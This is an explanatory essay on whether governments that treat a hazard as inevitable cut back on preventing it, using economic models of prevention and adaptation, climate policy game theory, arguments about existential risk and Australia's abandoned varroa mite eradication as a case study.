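# Does treating a risk as inevitable reduce government efforts to prevent it?

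## What does it mean to treat a risk as inevitable?

A judgement of inevitability is a government's stated or working belief that a hazard will occur whatever it does. A working belief is one that a ministry plans around, even if no minister ever announces it. For example, a health ministry might conclude that a new virus will enter the country whatever it does, which raises the question of whether it will then do less to keep the virus out. Similar questions arise with crop pests, a warming climate and, more recently, powerful artificial intelligence (AI). In each case officials can try to stop the hazard or try to live with it, and at some point they may decide that stopping it is no longer realistic.

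The question is partly one of vocabulary, because the fields that deal with hazards use the same words for quite different things.

### Prevention, adaptation and the trouble with "mitigation"

Prevention means trying to stop a hazard from arising, spreading or growing. For the virus, it includes monitoring farms where an animal infection might jump to people, and screening travellers at airports. Containment is a form of prevention used once the hazard exists. It limits where the hazard is, how much of it there is, or who has access to it, as when health officers isolate the first cases in one town, or a state allows only a few secure laboratories to hold samples.

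Adaptation is effort to reduce the harm a hazard does once it is present. A health ministry can do much of this work years before a virus arrives, by building hospital wards or stockpiling drugs. This still counts as adaptation because it reduces the harm the virus does after it arrives.

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt to it, and adaptation is one way to build it. The United Nations definition in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* also includes resisting and transforming. These abilities can conflict. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to measure how well countries could withstand AI-related risks, points out that coping with a shock means preserving the existing system, while adapting to it may mean changing that system.

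The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines prevention differently, as measures to avoid disaster risks. The examples in its glossary entry *Prevention* include dams, immunisation and engineering that lets a critical building survive an earthquake. A definition centred on the hazard would class that engineering as adaptation, because it does not weaken the earthquake.

"Mitigation" causes the most confusion. In climate policy it means reducing the source of the problem. The IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary from the UN body that assesses climate science, defines it as human intervention to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or enhance the sinks that absorb them. Disaster managers instead use the word to mean lessening the impacts of a hazardous event, and UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) includes a warning that climate policy defines it differently.

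In climate policy, mitigation means trying to stop the hazard, but pandemic planners use the word differently. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, describes mitigation as using limited interventions to delay and flatten the peak of an epidemic, while accepting that a similar number of people will eventually become infected. She contrasts it with suppression, which reverses the epidemic's growth and keeps a large part of the population uninfected, at least for a time. Imperial College London's *Report 9 impact of NPIs on COVID-19* made much the same distinction in March 2020. Pandemic mitigation is partly prevention and partly adaptation, because it slows the spread, but largely so that hospitals can cope. A minister who favours mitigating an influenza pandemic has therefore accepted most of the hazard.

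### What "inevitable" can claim

A person who calls a hazard inevitable may be making any of several claims, and they differ in what they imply for policy.

In the most modest sense, treating a risk as inevitable means expecting the hazard to occur at some time. Parents who know that a child starting nursery will catch a cold still teach the child to wash its hands, because the number of colds is not fixed. Hallett takes this position on pandemics, writing that another one is a question of "when" and not "if". This is compatible with her criticism of Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy, in which the first flaw she lists is its failure to consider prevention adequately.

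A stronger claim, about timing, is that the hazard will occur soon. For example, milk in the fridge will sour within the week, though freezing it would delay that for months. A claim about size is that the hazard will reach a given scale whatever happens. The claim that a leak under the sink will flood the whole kitchen is true if nobody can find the stopcock.

The claim that harm cannot be reduced concerns what happens after the hazard arrives. For example, once a crystal glass hits a stone floor, no quick reaction makes the loss smaller. The IPCC distinguishes hard adaptation limits, where no adaptive action can avoid intolerable risks, from soft limits, where options may exist but are not currently available. People often say "nothing can be done" about soft limits, where the obstacle may be a lack of money or a technology that is not yet available.

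Calling a hazard inevitable can also mean either that no one can stop it, as with the tide reaching a sandcastle, or only that one actor cannot stop it alone. If a tenant sets traps every night, mice will still return from the neighbouring flats, but the whole building acting together could get rid of them. Governments often say "we cannot stop it alone" about emissions and about technologies that rivals are also developing. That claim is as much about other people's choices as about the hazard, but in speeches it easily becomes "no one can stop it".

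A government can plan for a hazard without making any of these claims. The IPCC says its scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, and a city can rehearse its response to a severe flood without concluding that the flood is certain.

### The Idle Argument

The step from "it will happen" to "there is no point in trying" is old enough to have a name. Greek philosophers called it the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument. Cicero, in *de Fato* (in a 1914 edition), a treatise on fate set shortly after the death of Julius Caesar, gives it as advice to someone who is ill:

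1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero observes that the argument does not need fate. Its first clause can be replaced with "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover" without changing the rest. This version is closer to modern policy, since a forecaster can be confident about the future without believing in destiny. Cicero also remarks that anyone who obeyed the argument would do nothing at all in life, which is a good reason to suspect it but does not show where it goes wrong.

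Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed that everything happens by fate, thought the argument's mistake lay in the words "whether or not". He held that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other facts are complex because they require other events. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must also sleep with a woman, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also have an opponent. Such linked events are "co-fated", or "condestinate" in the translation in the Logic Museum's bilingual text. A patient's recovery may be co-fated with a doctor's visit. In that case, the first premise, that the patient will recover whether or not anyone calls a doctor, is false, because he recovers as a result of the call.

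People can easily make the same mistake with probabilities. Suppose forecasters see only a 2 per cent chance that a government will make a serious effort to keep out a pest. The pest has a 30 per cent chance of establishing itself with that effort and a 99 per cent chance without it. The overall forecast is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.99, or almost 98 per cent. A minister might read that figure as proof that effort is useless, even though effort would cut the probability by more than two-thirds. The forecast is high because the forecasters think a serious effort is very unlikely. The minister needs to know the hazard's responsiveness, meaning how much a given effort changes its probability, timing or size.

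Official findings sometimes describe this co-fated kind of inevitability. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), concluded that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "only became inevitable because of the acts and omissions of the four governments". It found that earlier restrictions might have made the first lockdown shorter or unnecessary. A lockdown is a response rather than a hazard, but the same reasoning applies to hazards. A claim that something is inevitable should specify a date, because an outcome nobody can avoid in late March may have been avoidable earlier that month.

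The sceptic Carneades thought Chrysippus's reply too hasty and offered a different argument. If every event follows from earlier causes in one connected web, he argued, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power, presumably not even calling the doctor. Since something plainly is in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still debate this. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the argument as effective against the Stoics.

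A ministry does not have to settle that dispute, but it may hear a political version of Carneades's worry, that efforts to prevent the risk would work but politics guarantees nobody will make them. This is a prediction about how governments will act, so a government that makes it about itself is well placed to prove it wrong.

Chrysippus's reply does not rule out inevitability in the strict sense, where the outcome is the same with or without the measure. Cicero draws a similar distinction between causes whose effects we cannot prevent and causes whose effects we can still shape. No known measure prevents a large natural earthquake, so money spent trying to stop one is wasted. That argument does not apply to strengthening the hospital, because doing so affects the number of deaths. Each reading of "inevitable", even where it is true in the strict sense, makes fewer measures pointless than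 the word alone suggests.

| Claim, if true whatever anyone does | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard will occur | Avoiding it for good | Delaying it, shrinking it, adaptation |
| It will occur soon | A long delay | Shrinking it, adaptation |
| It will reach a given size | Keeping it smaller | Delaying it, adaptation |
| Its harm cannot be reduced | Adaptation | Any prevention that still works |
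| No one can stop it | Stopping it, even jointly | Delaying it, shrinking it, adaptation |
| We alone cannot stop it | Stopping it single-handed | Joint action, a partial contribution, adaptation |

Prevention is pointless only if no one can influence whether the event occurs, when it occurs or how large it is. A finance minister may be right that some further warming is unavoidable, for example, but that does not establish how much there will be. Claiming that the harm is unavoidable strengthens the case for prevention, because if adaptation cannot help, any prevention that is still possible becomes more valuable.

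### How a fall in effort shows

Speeches and strategy papers can reveal a judgement of inevitability. Effort is harder to observe, and no single record captures it.

Spending is the easiest measure of prevention to collect and also the easiest to misread. Budgets record what a government pays for inspectors or vaccines, but a ban costs the treasury little and may prevent more than either. So a researcher also has to check whether the state has legal powers to quarantine, prohibit or compel, and whether it uses those powers or lets them lapse. Stringency has to be measured separately, because a rule can stay on the books while officials stop enforcing it or narrow its reach, as when a quarantine order for a whole county is cut back to a single orchard.

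Plans and exercises show what officials expect to do when a disaster happens. If an exercise starts with hospitals already full, officials are practicing adaptation rather than prevention, no matter how many agencies take part.

An option that nobody examined is the hardest to detect, because it leaves no budget line or repealed statute. A researcher has to list the options the government might have considered and then search the papers for each. Hallett had in mind a range of responses, from doing nothing to heavy restrictions on liberty, and could therefore report that the 2011 strategy never mentioned suppression. Such an omission does not show whether officials rejected the option without recording it or never thought of it.

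These are all proxies, and proxies are hard to interpret without a baseline. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their framework on Australia, they found it hard to say whether the country's resilience was adequate because they had no defined ideal or comparable scores from other countries. A study of prevention also needs a baseline, usually the same government's earlier effort or that of a similar government elsewhere.

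Another problem is how they classify measures. They list the screening of synthetic DNA orders under "adaptive capacity", which they use to include measures that make harm less likely. On a hazard-centred definition, such screening is prevention, because it keeps dangerous material from would-be attackers. Anyone who borrowed their categories would therefore record a government's expansion of screening as a turn towards adaptation.

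Shares of spending mislead in a similar way. Suppose a ministry spends £90 million on prevention and £10 million on adaptation, then £100 million on each the next year. Prevention's share falls from 90 to 50 per cent, even though spending on it has risen. If the ministry instead cuts the two budgets to £45 million and £5 million, spending on prevention halves but its share stays at 90 per cent.

Even the level of prevention spending does not settle whether adaptation has crowded out prevention, that is, caused it to fall, because that depends on what the ministry would otherwise have done. If it would have spent £120 million on prevention without the adaptation programme, then the programme reduced prevention spending by £20 million, despite the rise to £100 million. A cut, on the other hand, can be harmless, because a cheaper test may work just as well or the hazard may have shrunk.

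## When does it make sense to stop trying to prevent a hazard?

A government that cuts prevention may be making a mistake, or it may be moving money to where it does more good. The standard economic model for telling which comes from Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss (a stronger lock against burglary), from self-insurance, which lowers its size (a sprinkler system against fire). Courbage, Rey and Treich note in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the research that followed, that many measures do both, such as good brakes, which make a car crash less likely and less severe. Self-protection roughly corresponds to prevention and self-insurance to adaptation, but prevention can also delay or shrink a hazard, which the basic model leaves out.

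### The basic model

Let x be spending on prevention and a spending on adaptation. The hazard has probability p(x) and, if it happens, causes a loss L(a). A government that wants the smallest total bill will choose x and a to

minimise p(x)L(a) + x + a

The first term is the expected loss, and the other two are the cost of the measures. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that each extra pound lowers the probability or the loss by less than the pound before it. If the best plan includes some of each, it meets two conditions:

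−p′(x)L(a) = 1

−p(x)L′(a) = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in probability from one more pound of prevention, and L′(a) is the change in loss from one more pound of adaptation. Both are negative, hence the minus signs. The first condition means the government should keep spending on prevention until the last pound lowers the expected loss by one pound. That pound's benefit is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss that would remain after adaptation. The second condition is the same rule for adaptation, where the benefit is the fall in loss multiplied by the probability that the hazard happens.

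The probability appears only in the second condition, so a high probability is a good reason to adapt but has no direct bearing on whether to prevent the hazard. That depends on p′, the hazard's responsiveness to prevention. Giving up prevention altogether makes sense when even the first pound spent on it would lower the expected loss by less than a pound.

This test can give the wrong answer when returns do not diminish. Half a fence around a vegetable patch keeps out no rabbits, so the first pound spent on fencing looks wasted even if the whole fence is a bargain. In such cases the government has to compare complete programmes.

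### A worked example

Suppose a hazard would cause a loss of £100 million, and a £5 million programme would cut its probability from 0.95 to 0.85. The expected loss would fall from £95 million to £85 million, a saving of £10 million. If the probability were only 0.10 and the same programme would cut it to 0.09, the expected saving would be £1 million, which is less than the programme costs. The near-certain hazard is the better target, even though it will probably still happen.

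Adaptation changes the sum. Suppose the government can also halve the loss from the first hazard, at a cost of 20.

| Policy | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Prevention only | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Adaptation only | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Both | 25 | 42.5 | 67.5 |

Once adaptation has halved the loss, prevention saves only 5 and just breaks even. If adaptation worked slightly better, the government would be right to drop prevention. So a fall in prevention after a rise in adaptation is not in itself evidence of fatalism or confusion. Experiments can test whether people support prevention less after hearing about adaptation, but some drop in support can be rational.

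A careful government can still end up with a higher total cost because of the order in which it makes decisions, even if each one looks sensible at the time. Suppose a stronger prevention programme costs 45 and cuts the probability from 0.95 to 0.10. On its own, the programme brings the total cost to 55, the lowest available. But a government that has already paid for adaptation will reject the programme, because it would now save only 42.5, less than it costs. That government's total is 67.5.

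Splitting the work between ministries can have a similar effect. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) apply Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to whole countries, using the example of an island that floods every other year without dikes, every sixth year with 6-foot dikes and every eleventh year with 15-foot dikes. The island also stockpiles food in dry years, which dikes make easier by leaving more dry years between floods. To have 10 tonnes ready for a flood, it must set aside 10 tonnes in each dry year without dikes, 2 tonnes with the lower dikes and 1 tonne with the higher ones.

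An agency in charge of dikes may miss this. If the stockpile is large enough to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one, and the agency takes the cost of the stockpile as given, it sees nothing to gain from fewer floods and builds no dikes. The saving from prevention falls in another agency's budget. Ihori and McGuire call the result self-inflicted moral hazard and conclude that governments tend to focus too much on insurance and too little on lowering the risk. They deduce this from assumptions about how agencies behave, so their paper does not show how often real ministries make the error, but it does give a reason to check who counts the savings from prevention.

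### Where probability does matter

The model above counts only average costs. A cautious government may also care about how bad the worst case would be, which gives probability a separate role in the decision. If the hazard strikes despite prevention, the money spent on prevention is gone when the country most needs it, whereas money spent on adaptation reduces the damage.

According to Courbage and colleagues, Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that, for one common mathematical form of risk aversion, greater caution raises spending on prevention when the initial probability of the hazard is below one half and lowers it when the probability is above one half. This is partly because cutting a probability from 0.95 to 0.85 makes the outcome less certain, while cutting it from 0.15 to 0.05 makes it more certain. Greater caution always raises spending on adaptation that reliably works. It doesn't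 always do so when the adaptation might fail, as when flood gates jam, because a cautious government also fears paying for protection that doesn't work.

This is a legitimate argument for shifting from prevention to adaptation as a hazard becomes more likely. It is strongest when the spending and the loss are large compared with the country's income. For a programme costing 5 million pounds in a rich country, the average saving is a better guide.

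### Delaying a hazard that is certain

Delaying a hazard can be worthwhile even when it is certain to arrive. Suppose a hazard would cause a loss of 100, but spending 10 would delay it by three years, and in that time scientists will find a remedy that cuts the loss to 40. The total cost, including the spending, would fall from 100 to 50. In the formula, however, prevention appears worthless because p stays at 1 whatever the government spends.

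If the remedy is uncertain, the delay is worth 60 multiplied by the chance that the remedy arrives in time. A delay that costs 10 is therefore worthwhile if that chance is better than one in six. Without any prospect of a remedy, the case for delay is much weaker, because at an interest rate of 3 per cent, putting off a loss of 100 for three years saves only about 8.5. Delay is therefore worth most to a government that uses the time to seek a remedy, for example by funding the search for a vaccine. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for a related idea, the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability.

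Delay can also give time to learn more about a hazard. Courbage and colleagues define precaution as a prudent and temporary activity undertaken while a risk is imperfectly known. Suppose an invasive weed has appeared in a lake, and there is a one in four chance that divers could remove it. If they could, removal would cost 40 and avoid a loss of 100, a net gain of 60. Holding the weed in one bay for a year while biologists find out whether removal is possible is therefore worth a quarter of 60, or 15. If containment costs 5, the lake's managers should pay for it, even though the biologists will probably find that removal is impossible. The managers can still give up next year, but they cannot reverse a decision to give up now once the weed has spread.

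### Substitutes and complements

Adaptation and prevention are substitutes in the basic formula, because anything that lowers the loss also lowers the benefit of making it less likely. Climate policy documents often call the two complementary. In *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013) attribute much of this disagreement to different meanings of the word. Economics supports the claim if it means that the best plan usually includes both. But economists call two measures complements only when a fall in the cost of one makes it best to do more of both. Ingham and colleagues find that adaptation and cutting emissions are generally substitutes by this definition. *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change* (Breton and Sbragia, 2025), a survey of game-theoretic models, describes the exception to this finding, which occurs when cutting emissions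 lowers the future cost of adapting.

Adaptation can make prevention more valuable. Suppose a river will rise high enough to pour over any wall a town could build, causing a loss of 100 with or without one. Prevention upstream would hold the river to a lower level, at which the loss would be 60 without a wall and 20 with one. Prevention therefore saves 40 without the wall and 80 with it, because the wall works only if the river stays within the range it can handle.

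Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools for reducing the risk of climate impacts*, studied the likelihood of flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers and found that cutting emissions did not always make adaptation more effective. When the climate changed smoothly and manageably, cutting emissions made adaptation better at keeping flood risk below a critical threshold. When the effects varied over time, cutting emissions could make adaptation less productive for some periods.

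Cutting emissions and adapting also work on different timescales. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), emission cuts bring global benefits that would hardly be noticeable until around the middle of the century, while the benefits of adaptation are largely local and can be immediate. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, used a model of the climate and the economy to find the best sequence, which was to invest early in cutting emissions and spend heavily on adaptation a few decades later. They concluded that being able to adapt later does not justify postponing the cuts. They call the two complements, although a plan that uses both at different times would fit the everyday meaning of the word as well as the technical one.

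### Shared benefits and local benefits

The reasoning so far applies to a single government that pays for prevention and receives all its benefits. But for many hazards, prevention in one country protects every country, while adaptation protects only the country that pays for it.

Imagine ten identical countries, each facing climate damage of 10. Cutting emissions costs a country 5 and lowers the damage in every country by 1. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and suffers no damage. But each country gains only 1 from its own cut, so it has no reason to act alone. A sea wall costs 3 and prevents 60 per cent of a country's own damage, saving it 6. Acting separately, all ten therefore build walls, and each loses 7 (3 for the wall and 4 in remaining damage) instead of 5. Once the walls are up, one country's emissions cut saves only 0.4 in each country, or 4 altogether. That is less than the 5 it costs,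 so even a treaty to cut emissions is no longer worthwhile.

In the general models that Breton and Sbragia survey, a country acting alone cuts emissions until the cost of a further cut equals the damage it would avoid at home, while countries acting together count the damage avoided everywhere. In the models of Ingham and colleagues, countries that act separately always emit more and adapt more than countries that act together. In the simplest models, one country's cuts lead others to emit more, because those cuts reduce the climate damage they face.

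Adaptation can make this worse if it comes first. Breton and Sbragia describe a 2009 model by Zehaie in which two countries can make irreversible investments in adaptation before they decide on their emissions. By adapting early, a country shows that it will have less need to cut emissions later, which shifts some of the burden of cutting them to the other country. Both countries do this, and both adapt more than would be best for the pair. Adaptation has no such strategic effect if it happens at the same time as the emission decisions or after them.

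Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2018) argue in *Climate agreements in a mitigation-adaptation game* that the fear that adaptation will weaken emission cuts may be unwarranted. A country that has adapted to heavy pollution suffers little from a bit more. If other countries cut their emissions, it will invest less in adaptation, and each remaining tonne of pollution may then hurt it more, giving it a reason to cut as well. Cuts by one country can therefore encourage cuts by others, which can support larger treaties that no member wants to leave.

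Breton and Sbragia report that, in Borrero and Rubio's 2022 model of 100 countries, a treaty that includes every country is stable only if adaptation can remove more than 99.95 per cent of climate damage. Results are better in some models where countries agree on adaptation first and coordinate both adaptation and emissions. Most of these models assume identical countries and only a few rounds of decisions, so they are more useful for identifying incentives than for predicting what a real treaty would achieve.

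A government that cannot stop a hazard alone can have a sound reason to spend on adaptation. But if every government reasons this way, they may together abandon prevention that would have been cheaper for all of them. Before giving up on prevention, a government should consider what its effort would achieve by itself and whether it would change what other governments do.

### Does a higher risk make prevention worth less?

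In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to lower the value of reducing it, which seems to contradict the lesson of the basic model. Existential risks threaten human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, and people who think these risks are high often conclude that reducing them is overwhelmingly important. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents Thorstad's argument as a case for optimism, but the argument is about how much prevention is worth, not whether pessimism makes people less motivated.

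Suppose that each century of human existence has value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

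Suppose an action reduces the risk in this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gains v for that century and then faces a future worth v(1 − r)/r, so surviving is worth v/r in total.

A relative cut lowers this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. This raises the chance of survival by fr, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth half a century of human existence, the same as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent.

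An absolute cut lowers the risk from r to r − d, where d is a fixed amount. It raises the chance of survival by d, so it is worth dv/r, which falls as r rises. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005v when it is 20 per cent.

This is consistent with the basic model, despite appearances. Suppose the risk is s this century and r in every later century. Surviving this century is still worth v/r, so reducing s by d is still worth dv/r, however large s is. Prevention loses value because later risks make survival worth less, just as there is less reason to repair the roof of a house that is due for demolition.

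Thorstad also tests more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, a 10 per cent relative cut is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent and 50v when it is 0.2 per cent. If every century has the same value and the risk is a constant 20 per cent, even an action that cut the risk by 10 per cent in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v.

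The main reply is that the risk may be high only for a limited period. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this the "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, after which the risk falls to a much lower level. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

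fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S

where S is the value of reaching the safe period. The first term is less than v. The second is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones and by the value of safety. With a risk of 20 per cent during the perilous period, a 10 per cent relative cut has these values:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
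|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares the decision whether to keep trying to prevent a hazard to the choice facing someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts for one weekend. If it lasts all year, the person is so unlikely to survive that the money is better spent on making their remaining days happy.

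Thorstad doubts that the perilous period will be short. If new technology is why risk is high today, more powerful technology could raise it further. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds their accounts short on detail. Others hope that settling other planets will help, but this would protect much less against dangers that people create than against asteroids. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety and so reduce the risk. He objects, however, that safety benefits every country, so each is tempted to leave the spending to others, and that some safety technologies create new dangers. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the perilous period.

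These doubts weaken the reply less than they may seem to. Suppose someone gives only a 10 per cent chance to two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent. The 10 per cent cut is then worth about 16v, or 160 times its value under a constant risk, because most of the expected value comes from the small chance of a long and safe future. Thorstad also argues only that reducing existential risk may lack the astronomical value that some philosophers claim for it, and he accepts that more spending on it could still be quite valuable.

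## How do governments officially give up on eradicating a pest, and what happens next?

Australia has written rules for deciding when to stop trying to eradicate a plant pest. A committee makes this decision on a recorded date, so researchers can compare what officials did before and after it.

### The Australian rules

The Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed is a legally binding agreement between Australia's federal, state and territory governments, the national bodies for particular crops, and Plant Health Australia, which administers it. It covers how they jointly manage an outbreak and share the cost.

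The Consultative Committee on Emergency Plant Pests, chaired by Australia's Chief Plant Protection Officer, gives technical advice on each response, and the National Management Group makes the decisions. The group's members are the heads of the government agriculture agencies and of the affected industry organisations, according to *Varroa Mite Response Arrangements*, from South Australia's department of primary industries (PIRSA). The affected industries therefore help decide when to stop trying to eradicate a pest.

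Officials can give up on eradicating a pest if eradication is either technically infeasible or not worth its cost. Technical feasibility depends on whether action can eliminate the pest, not on how likely the pest is to spread if nobody acts.

Plant Health Australia's *Transition to Management* (2022) sets out what happens when an eradication attempt fails:

1. The committee advises that eradication is no longer feasible or worth its cost, and that existing measures are not enough to manage the pest.
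2. If the management group agrees, a "transition to management" phase begins, and the lead agency rewrites the response plan.
3. The management group approves the new plan. The parties then have up to 12 months to carry it out, or longer in exceptional circumstances.
4. The management group declares the phase over, and the joint funding ends.

The parties added this phase to the deed in 2016. Before then, the joint arrangements ended once officials declared a pest ineradicable. There was no clear way to agree on or pay for anything further, so growers could be left without a national programme. The new phase pays for work such as training, research and pesticide registration, which is mostly adaptation.

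Making it easier to give up on eradication might tempt officials to do so sooner. Animal Health Australia's *Transition to Management* (2026), which covers the parallel agreement for animal diseases, comes close to acknowledging this. It advises agencies to plan for the transition phase as early as possible, but adds that planning for it does not mean the response will end there. It also suggests that a new technology, such as a vaccine, could be a reason to review the plan.

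Neither agreement lets the parties share the cost of activities that continue after the phase ends, and the plant guidance gives containment as an example. Suppose a beetle occupies two valleys, and inspectors could hold it there indefinitely for A$2 million a year. During an eradication programme, all the parties share that cost. After the phase ends, the state where the valleys are has to pay alone, although its neighbours also benefit, so it will probably do less than they would all like. The parties can still share the cost, but they have to negotiate a new, separate agreement to do so.

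### Fifteen months of fighting varroa

*Varroa destructor* is a mite that feeds on honey bees and carries viruses between them. An infested colony usually dies within three years if untreated. Australia stayed free of the mite for much longer than most beekeeping countries, but few experts thought this would last. In *Beekeeper attitudes towards the management of Varroa destructor in Australia*, Sattler, Barron and Colin (2025) call the mite's arrival "inevitable and expected".

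Australia prepared to fight varroa anyway. Chris Anderson, the deputy chief plant protection officer of New South Wales (NSW), described the preparations in a talk that the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry published as *What can we learn from the response to Varroa destructor in Australia* (2025). The bee industry published a contingency plan in 2012. In 2017, NSW began a yearly drive to get beekeepers to test their hives. After a national exercise in 2018, NSW officials wrote a plan for eradicating any varroa found at a port.

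On 22 June 2022, a laboratory identified varroa mites in samples from the "sentinel" hives that officials keep at the Port of Newcastle to detect new arrivals. Only three of the six hives had mites, and the worst had five. But nearby hives had more, and the mites had probably come from still more heavily infested colonies further north, according to the *National Varroa Mite (Varroa destructor) Response Plan* (2024). The eradication plan had wrongly assumed that the port was the centre of the outbreak.

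Officials killed managed hives in the eradication zones, poisoned wild colonies and restricted the movement of bees. By January 2024 they had inspected 68,184 hives and killed 47,060. According to Dominiak's (2024) account of the first 100 days of the response, the initial national fund was A$65 million, and success would have been the world's first eradication of varroa.

Eradication can be worth attempting even when it is unlikely to succeed. In June 2023 the management group again judged eradicating varroa feasible and worth the cost, and raised the limit on shared spending to A$132 million (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, *National Management Group Communiqué*, 2023). According to the same notice, established varroa could cost Australia more than A$70 million a year. Over ten years that is A$700 million, ignoring interest. Spending the full A$132 million would therefore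 pay for itself if it raised the chance of a varroa-free decade by about 19 percentage points.

In late August 2023, inspectors found the mite in the Riverina and Sunraysia, inland regions far from Newcastle. On 1 September the management group confirmed that eradication would continue (Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, 2023). It confirmed this again on 8 September and allowed officials to set the size of new eradication zones case by case (*National Management Group Communiqué*, 2023). On 19 September it abandoned the eradication effort, a decision for which the department's *Varroa destructor* (2023) gives technical reasons, not cost.

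By then the response had cost A$101 million. The NSW Government gave three reasons for the failure. Some beekeepers had skipped compulsory tests or moved hives illegally. The new detections showed that the mite was more widespread, and had been present longer, than officials had thought. The control area had also grown to more than 16,000 square kilometres, which stretched the eradication teams to their limit.

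### Did Australia give up too early or too late?

The decision to stop came only 11 days after the second reaffirmation, but Anderson's account suggests that the trouble started a year earlier. The number of known infested apiaries (groups of hives) rose quickly until August 2022, then levelled off until about January 2023 because searching had slowed. The response did not have enough people to search for mites, kill hives and bait wild bees everywhere at once. Officials then moved from an emergency team, which could call in extra staff quickly, to an ordinary programme, partly because the crisis seemed to be easing.

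More efficient searches from January 2023 found more mites, so the area that needed treatment kept growing. Eradication measures covered about 2 per cent of NSW in the early phases and 6 per cent by September 2023. The share of registered beekeepers directly affected doubled from one in six to one in three. Many beekeepers lost confidence in the response after hearing that eradication was on track while new detections kept appearing around them. Some also objected to the poison and to the destruction of hives. The loss of public support reduced the chance of eradication, because low compliance made the mite harder to find.

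Anderson argues that officials focused too much on carrying out the plan efficiently and too little on whether it was working. He recommends that agencies ask experts outside the response whether its measures are working, and reconsider eradication as soon as they lack the resources to carry out the plan as designed. Otherwise, he warns, they may be slow to abandon an eradication effort that is no longer justified.

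Anderson worked on the response and stresses that he is speaking with hindsight. His criticism counts against the worry that officials give up too easily. If he is right, the management group kept going longer than the evidence justified, and a fuller early search might have led it to stop sooner or to commit more people while the infested area was small. It is unclear from his account whether committing more people would have worked.

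The failed campaign may still have delayed the mite's spread. Scott Hansen, then head of the NSW Department of Primary Industries, put the delay at more than a year. If each year of delay avoided A$70 million in losses, about 17 months would repay the A$101 million, not counting beekeepers' uncompensated costs. But Hansen did not estimate how fast the mite would have spread without the campaign, so the true delay is uncertain.

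A federal investigation could not establish how or when the mite entered the country. In *Honey bee industry disappointed by inconclusive Varroa investigation* (2026), the Australian Honey Bee Industry Council asks the government to publish a full review of the lessons, including weaknesses in biosecurity. The council argues that officials will find it harder to keep another pest from entering the same way if they don't know the route.

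### What stopped and what continued

The decision of 19 September changed some measures immediately and left others in place.

| Measure | During eradication | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Killing hives | Compulsory in eradication zones | Voluntary, then ended in early 2024 |
| Poisoning wild bees | 1,270 bait stations | Ended, with all stations removed |
| Limits on moving hives | Strict eradication zones | Looser zones, meant to last no more than 12 months |
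| Testing hives in NSW | Compulsory | Still compulsory every 16 weeks in early 2024 |
| Training beekeepers | A supporting activity | The largest part of the new plan |

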